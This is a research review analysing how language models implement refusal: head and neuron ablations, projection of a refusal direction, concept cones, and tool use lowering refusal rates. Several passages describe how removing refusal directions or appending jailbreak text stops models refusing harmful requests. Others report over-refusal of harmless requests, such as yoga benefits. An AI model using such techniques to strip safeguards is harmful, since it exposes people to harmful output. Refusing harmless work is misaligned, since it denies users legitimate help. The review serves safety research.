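*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model uses the same components to decline a question it can't answer and a request it shouldn't fulfil. The researchers wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set contained one prompt for each kind of refusal and an answerable version of each. In specially tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, they removed five or ten attention heads and measured how far the model's internal state moved along directions associated with refusal.

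### Were these components necessary?

The evidence that a component is necessary for refusal is strongest for the heads that Zhou and colleagues found, at least in Llama-2-7b-chat, because changing one of them altered most of the responses. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, because scores on ordinary benchmarks changed little. Nonsensical output also counted as a failure to answer, so it could only have lowered the reported share of harmful requests answered.

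But the result depends heavily on how they disabled the head. Making the head attend equally to all earlier tokens, so that it couldn't pick out the important ones, produced the large effects. When they instead shrank the output of a single head chosen for a whole set almost to nothing, the share of harmful requests that the model answered changed by no more than 0.02. A head that averages over the whole prompt still sends a signal to later layers, and a misleading signal might disrupt refusal more than no signal would. If so, the model could refuse without the head's normal output, as long as the head doesn't send a misleading one.

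The contrast may also arise partly because the two methods picked largely different heads. Zhou and colleagues suggest that redundancy lets a component's influence persist after ablation, so researchers may mistake some safety heads for unimportant ones. They did not test this compensation hypothesis. Disabling the same head in both ways and recording how later components respond would help separate these explanations.

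The neuron result of Herring and colleagues is harder to interpret because they counted refusals by looking for typical phrases. When a language model instead rated the responses for harmful compliance, scores rose by an average of 31 per cent for the Qwen models but only 6 per cent for the Llama models. Many Llama responses may have stopped sounding like refusals without giving the help requested.

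Another problem is that the baseline changes between comparisons. The intact Llama-3.2-1B refused 43.4 per cent of the benchmark prompts in one and 90 per cent in another. The paper attributes the difference to the number of prompts used to select the neurons, but that can't explain it, because the intact model's refusal rate doesn't depend on which neurons were selected.

The intervention appears to have done little general damage. The responses contained few repeated phrases, and average accuracy on a test of general knowledge stayed within one percentage point of the original. But Herring and colleagues report no comparison with random neurons. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *When Thinking Backfires*. When they set neurons associated with refusal to zero in several models, the rate of harmful responses rose by an average of 13.26 per cent, whereas it fell by 2.19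 per cent with random neurons. Mathematical accuracy also fell, by 18.19 per cent compared with 7.32 per cent for random neurons. The chosen neurons clearly mattered more for safety than random ones did, but they also mattered more for mathematics.

Son and colleagues didn't measure responses in their head experiments, so there is no evidence that the heads they studied are necessary for refusing. Removing the selected heads lowered the internal measure more than removing random heads did, partly because the researchers had selected heads whose outputs pointed along the direction. Removing such heads should lower the measure unless something later restores it, so the drop suggests that compensation was incomplete. Comparing the drop with the heads' combined contribution would have shown how much compensation occurred.

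### Can they start a refusal?

Activating a gate should cause refusal, but few of these studies tested this. Zhou and colleagues only disabled heads. Herring and colleagues doubled the activations of their neurons and report the results for one question, about picking a lock. The smallest Llama model refused more firmly, while Qwen2.5-3B produced repetitive text. Both models had already refused the question with normal activations, so the experiment doesn't show that the neurons can make a model refuse a harmless request.

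Son and colleagues inserted the activations of their selected heads into runs on answerable prompts, which moved the internal state towards refusal more than inserting activations from random heads did. They don't report whether the model then refused, and they caution that the results don't establish a complete causal circuit. The best evidence that a head can start refusals is still the automated count of 58 refusals in Phi-4-mini after one head's activation was inserted.

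### Is there only one?

None of these results shows that the components are unique. Zhou and colleagues found that most single heads have negligible effects, so there can't be many other heads that are individually necessary, but there could still be backups.

The neuron experiments suggest that switching off different groups of neurons can have a similar effect on refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, Herring and colleagues lowered refusals from 88.9 to 5.1 per cent by switching off neurons selected from 16 prompts, and from 90 to 34 per cent by switching off neurons selected from 200. If there were a single gate and the larger sample had identified it more accurately, switching off those neurons should have lowered refusals at least as much. The inconsistent baselines make this comparison less reliable, and Herring and colleagues don't report how many neurons the two groups share.

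The claim that training creates the gate is also weaker than it looks. Herring and colleagues report that the same method had no meaningful effect on refusal in base models, which have not been instruction-tuned, but most of those models refused too rarely for a reduction to show. In the base model that refused most often, Qwen2.5-72B, the rate fell from 35.4 to 21.2 per cent, a proportionally larger drop than in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B.

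The components are also in very different layers. The most important safety head in Llama-2-7b-chat is in layer 2 of 32, where it is more likely to supply information about the request than to determine the final decision. Replacing all of that model's attention weights with those from before safety training left it nearly as safe, which suggests that the head's contribution comes mostly from general pretraining. In the three models Frank analysed fully, his gate candidates are between a third of the way and halfway through the layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, 87 per cent of the 200 neurons that best distinguish harmful from harmless prompts are in the last three layers, close to the output.

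These components come from different models, so they don't form one circuit. But a model could stop refusing if researchers disrupt an early step that reads the request, a middle step that passes on a signal, or a late step that writes the refusal. Calling all three steps a gate hides their different roles. Only Frank's study directly tested whether later heads depend on one of these steps, and it tested only the middle one.

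A component may also gate one kind of refusal but not another. In the tuned Llama and Qwen models, removing the heads that Son and colleagues associated with a lack of knowledge generally had a larger effect on questions the model couldn't answer than on unsafe requests. In Gemma, removing the corresponding heads moved unsafe requests in the opposite direction on the same internal measure. Researchers who tested only one kind of refusal would have missed this and could have mistaken a specialised head for a general gate.

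## Does removing a refusal direction avoid the problem?

Removing a direction avoids part of the problem. After a researcher ablates one head, any later component can supply the missing signal. Removing a direction from the residual stream at every layer also deletes whatever a backup component writes along that direction. But later components can still respond along other directions, and the result does not show which components produce the refusal.

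### What the projection removes

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the average residual-stream vector on harmful requests with the average on harmless ones. The difference between the two, scaled to length one, is the refusal direction r̂. They removed it from a vector x with the projection

x' = x − (r̂·x) r̂.

The number r̂·x measures how far x extends along r̂, and the formula subtracts that much of r̂ from x. For example, if r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 5), then r̂·x is 7 and x' is (0.8, −0.6). The result has no extent along r̂, and the part of x at right angles to r̂ is unchanged.

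Arditi and colleagues applied the projection at every layer and every token position. A later head can still write along r̂, but the next projection removes that contribution before another layer can read it. This prevents the kind of repair that an ordinary ablation allows.

Removing the refusal direction r̂ doesn't prevent every form of self-repair. Later components can still support refusal by writing along other directions. Ahmad and colleagues conjectured that components that oppose refusal in response to r̂ may oppose it less once r̂ is removed. Projecting out r̂ also shortens the activation vector, so normalisation enlarges what remains.

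Like zero ablation, the projection sets the signal along r̂ to zero, which may not be a neutral value. Suppose the signal averages 8 on harmful requests and 2 on harmless ones. Replacing the harmful average with the harmless one would subtract 6, but the projection subtracts 8. Part of the effect could then come from pushing the signal below its normal level for a harmless request.

If a model still refuses after researchers remove a refusal direction, a later component may be doing more than it did before, which would be self-repair. Another component may instead be doing what it always did, which would be a parallel route. Or the removal may have been incomplete and left some of the original signal in place.

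### The evidence for a single direction

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The intact models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction lowered the refusal rates. A separate classifier also found more unsafe content in the responses, so the models had not merely dropped their usual refusal phrases. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

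This is stronger evidence of necessity than most evidence for single heads or groups of neurons. The effect appeared in every model, on requests that were not used to choose the direction, and Arditi and colleagues report little effect on other abilities. Refusal in these models depended on the direction, at least for this kind of request.

Projecting out the refusal direction r̂ doesn't show whether refusal depended on any one component, because the result is the same whether control is spread over many heads or concentrated in one. Suppose a model refuses when the signal along r̂ is above 3, and three heads each write 2. Removing one head leaves 4, so the model still refuses, even without self-repair. Projecting out r̂ leaves 0. It would also leave 0 if one head wrote all 6 and two backups could replace it.

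In the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, Arditi and colleagues identified the eight heads that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction on harmful requests. These heads normally attended to the request itself. When the researchers appended text that stops the model from refusing, the heads attended to that text instead and wrote much less along the direction. This links the heads to the refusal direction, but Arditi and colleagues didn't test whether refusal depends on any of them.

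They also acknowledge that the meaning of the direction is unclear. It might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than a decision to refuse. Adding it at one layer causes refusal, so something after that layer must respond to it, and in that respect the direction resembles a gate. But many components can write to a direction and many can read from it, so it can be a bottleneck for refusal even if no single component gates refusal.

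### Which components write the direction?

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, looked for the components that supply the refusal signal in Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral-Small-3.2. They first removed the refusal direction from the residual stream at one layer and measured how many harmful prompts got a harmful response. They then tried to reproduce this effect by projecting the direction out of the outputs of selected attention and MLP layers before that point.

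The first step gives some evidence about repair. Components after the chosen layer could write the direction again, but the rates Siu and colleagues report imply that about nine in ten harmful prompts got a harmful response in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. So later layers did not rebuild enough of the signal to restore most refusals. This may be a favourable case, because the researchers chose the layer where the intervention worked best.

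In the second step, blocking 10 to 13 components, or 28 to 48 per cent of those before the chosen layer, produced 88 to 101 per cent of the original effect. Siu and colleagues call the mechanism sparse, which it is relative to the whole model. But each component is an entire attention or MLP layer, so the mechanism is much larger than a single gate.

Siu and colleagues started their search with a larger set of components blocked from writing the refusal direction, then released them one at a time. At first, releasing any one component made almost no difference. The researchers interpret this as redundancy and warn that components can compensate for one another in ways that change their apparent roles. Unlike an ordinary ablation, this test lets one component write the direction while the others remain blocked. It shows that no single component in the set could restore refusal by writing the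 direction itself. The test would miss an earlier gate that works by activating later components to write the direction, because those components were still blocked.

The selected components supplied only 50 to 63 per cent of the difference between harmful and harmless requests along the direction, yet blocking them had nearly the full effect. A model can therefore stop refusing while much of the signal remains, and an incomplete intervention can look complete when responses are the only thing counted.

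In another test, the researchers blocked only the components that the search had left out. The success rate was 1.6 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 3.3 per cent in Phi-4-mini, where the intervention had missed the main writers. It was 17.8 per cent in Mistral and 34.6 per cent in Qwen3-4B. So in Qwen, blocking either of two sets with no shared components could stop some refusals. As with Yavuz's groups of neurons, separate contributions and narrow refusal margins explain this better than one set backing up the other, though Siu and colleagues suggest that Qwen encodes refusal more redundantly.

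Two MLP layers in Qwen3-4B are harder to explain. They appeared to write against the refusal direction, yet releasing them made the intervention about ten percentage points less effective. They may have opposed refusal at first and begun to support it once the rest of the signal had gone. A simpler possibility is that they supported refusal all along. Siu and colleagues measured each layer's contribution as the difference between harmful and harmless requests, so a layer that supports refusal on both, but less on harmful ones, would get a negative score. Recording the two layers' outputs before and after the other components were blocked would show which explanation is right.

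The direction also carries more than refusal, at least in Phi-4-mini. Blocking every component before the chosen layer lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 22.4 points. A narrower intervention had nearly the same effect on refusal but lowered the score by only 2.0 points, so general damage does not explain the loss of refusal.

### Several directions or one signal?

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) challenged the idea that there is only one refusal direction. They used gradients, rather than subtracting averages, to search for directions that reduce refusal when removed and cause it when added. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found sets of up to five such directions at right angles to one another. Combining the directions in a set, with no negative weights, gave further directions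 that could have the same effects. They call the region containing these combinations a concept cone. The effects were less reliable in cones with more dimensions, particularly in smaller models.

Since removing one direction is enough to reduce refusal, the other directions in the cone are not full backups for it. A single mechanism can also produce a cone. Suppose the residual stream contains two numbers, and the model refuses when their sum is above 4. On a harmful request both are 3, so the sum is 6. Removing either number reduces the sum to 3, and removing the diagonal direction between them reduces it to 0. Removing any direction in between reduces it to a value between 0 and 3. The model stops refusing in every case, so these directions form a two-dimensional cone, even though refusal depends only on the sum.

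Wollschläger and colleagues recognised that directions at right angles may still affect each other and proposed a stricter test. They measured how prominent a direction is by its cosine similarity to the residual stream, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Let x be the vector in the intact model, x₁ the vector in a run with direction r₁ removed, and x₂ the vector in a run with r₂ removed. The two directions are representationally independent if, at every layer tested,

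cos(x₁, r₂) = cos(x, r₂) and cos(x₂, r₁) = cos(x, r₁).

So removing either direction must leave the other as prominent as before. Any change would show that the two interact, and its sign helps show how. If the model compensated for the loss of r₁ by writing more along r₂, then r₂ would become more prominent. But in Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing either of two refusal directions at right angles made the other less prominent in later layers, with no sign of repair between them.

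They then added the independence condition to the search and still found several directions whose removal reduced refusal more than removing random ones did. Each further direction had a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together stopped more refusals, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the direction found by subtracting averages. Removing several directions found by subtracting averages at different layers brought no such gain.

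This is fairly good evidence for parallel routes. When some refusals remain after one independent direction is removed, the other directions have not become more prominent, so they were probably already contributing. But the test measures how strongly a direction is present, not how much it affects the response. The direction r₂ might affect a later component only once r₁ is gone, in which case its effect on refusal would grow while its prominence stayed the same. Comparing the loss of refusal margin from removing both directions together with the losses from removing each separately would test for this.

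The search also used the same target responses for every direction, which Wollschläger and colleagues note may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be. Removing the older direction can also affect more than refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, it lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from 61.1 to 52.8. Removing a direction from the new search lowered the score to 56.7.

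### Harmfulness and refusal

Some of these directions may carry different information. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness at the user's instruction and another for refusal at the tokens that follow it, and that the two have separate causal effects. A model could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around its safety training) had stopped it from refusing.

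So a model that stops refusing after a projection may still detect harm. If some refusals remain, the harmfulness signal may be reaching the output by another path. The separation does not show whether that path was already active or became active after the removal. It also does not answer Frank's question of which components turn detected harm into refusal.

### Different kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusals in 11 categories, including requests that were unsafe, beyond the model's abilities or missing necessary details. Each category had its own direction, and the directions for safety and content policy were more alike than the rest. Steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but several components of refusal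 remained after ablation.

The paper explains this by a core of features that all the categories share, plus others that are specific to a category. If so, the categories could feed a common refusal step as an OR combination, where any one of them is enough to trigger it. The remaining refusals would then be more likely to come from a parallel route than from repair, though incomplete removal of the shared core could also leave some.

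Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested Gemma-2-9B on harmful requests and on questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt says. They extracted about 16,000 features at a middle layer, then switched off the 250 most associated with each category. Switching off the harm features cut refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 55 per cent and left refusals of questions about the model at 100 per cent. Switching off the features for questions about the model cut refusals of those questions to 35 per cent, but refusals of harmful requests fell only to 95 per cent. Switching off random features had no effect, and the model answered ordinary questions throughout.

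These figures come from a program that looks for typical phrases. Khindkar and Povarova also had a language model sort the responses into formal refusals, deflections that avoid the request without openly refusing it, and everything else. The table compares the two measures, in per cent. There were only 20 prompts in each category.

| Requests | Features switched off | Refusals by phrases | Formal refusals | Deflections | Neither |
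|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | None | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harm group | 55 | 70 | 5 | 25 |
| About the model | None | 100 | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| About the model | Self-reference group | 35 | 40 | 50 | 10 |

Judging by the phrase count, most refusals to answer questions about the model disappeared. By the second measure, the model still avoided 90 per cent of these questions, often in different words. A separate compliance score rose by only 0.20 on a five-point scale, with an interval that includes zero. For harmful requests, that score rose by 0.85, with an interval that excludes zero. The harm features therefore affected whether the model refused, but the self-reference features may have mainly affected how it refused.

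A model's wording can also change while it continues to refuse. When Khindkar and Povarova added the harm direction on questions about the model, the rate of words such as "dangerous" and "harmful" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, but the model usually still refused. Adding random directions did not raise the rate.

The model most likely still refused so many harmful requests because the intervention was incomplete. The researchers switched off a small share of the features at one layer, and switching off more of them reduced refusals further. Later layers could also have rebuilt the harm signal, since nothing blocked them. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need to measure the signal just after the intervention and again in later layers.

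Khindkar and Povarova argue that the two categories use separate circuits instead of feeding a common refusing step. Their evidence is that removing harm features had almost no effect at layer 9 and a clear effect at layers 20 and 31, whereas removing self-reference features had a smaller effect at all three. But two detectors that form at different depths and feed the same later step could also produce this pattern. At layer 31, removing the harm features also made the model comply more with questions about itself, as one would expect if the two kinds of refusal share a late stage. They tested only three of 42 layers, so the question remains open.

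### Chat and tool use

Refusal can also depend on how a model is meant to carry out a request. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same harmful tasks in an ordinary chat and in a setting where they could call tools, such as a function that sends an email. Every model's refusal rate was lower with tools, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. In Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 94.1 to 9.6 per cent. Part of the drop appeared when the tools were visible but the instructions asked for an answer in prose.

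The models still encoded the information that the requests were harmful. A direction that separated harmful from benign requests in chat also separated them with tools (AUC 0.76 to 0.91). With tools, the models seemed to need a stronger harm signal to refuse than in chat. Among the third of requests with the weakest signal, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat at comparable signal levels.

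The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Rodríguez and colleagues used a language model to identify refusals in chat but checked for the relevant tool call in the other setting. The tasks also ask for actions that a model cannot carry out in chat. If we add up the reported categories, the models refused between 23 and 61 per cent of the benign requests in chat, so some of their refusals of harmful requests there may have had little to do with harm.

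To see whether the two settings use different components, Rodríguez and colleagues selected late MLP neurons that contributed more to the harm signal in one setting than in the other. In seven of the eight models, ablating the neurons selected for one setting reduced the harm signal in that setting more than ablating the neurons selected for the other. The pattern was less clear in the eighth model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP neurons. Attention heads showed no consistent split between the settings. The neuron results suggest that the harm signal takes partly separate routes in the two settings, but the experiment didn't measure refusals, so it doesn't show that either group of neurons gates refusal.

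Repair cannot explain the lower refusal rate with tools, because the two settings differed in their prompts and nobody had removed anything from the model. The gap does limit what a projection experiment in chat can show. A direction that is necessary for refusal in chat might matter less when the model can call tools, or a smaller change to it might have the same effect. Rodríguez and colleagues found some evidence for the second possibility. On tasks that a model refused in both settings, weaker removal of a refusal direction stopped refusals when the model had tools. They call this result suggestive, since the intervention might have fitted one setting better than the other. A smaller refusal margin with tools would be enough to explain this result, even if the model compensates equally well in both settings.
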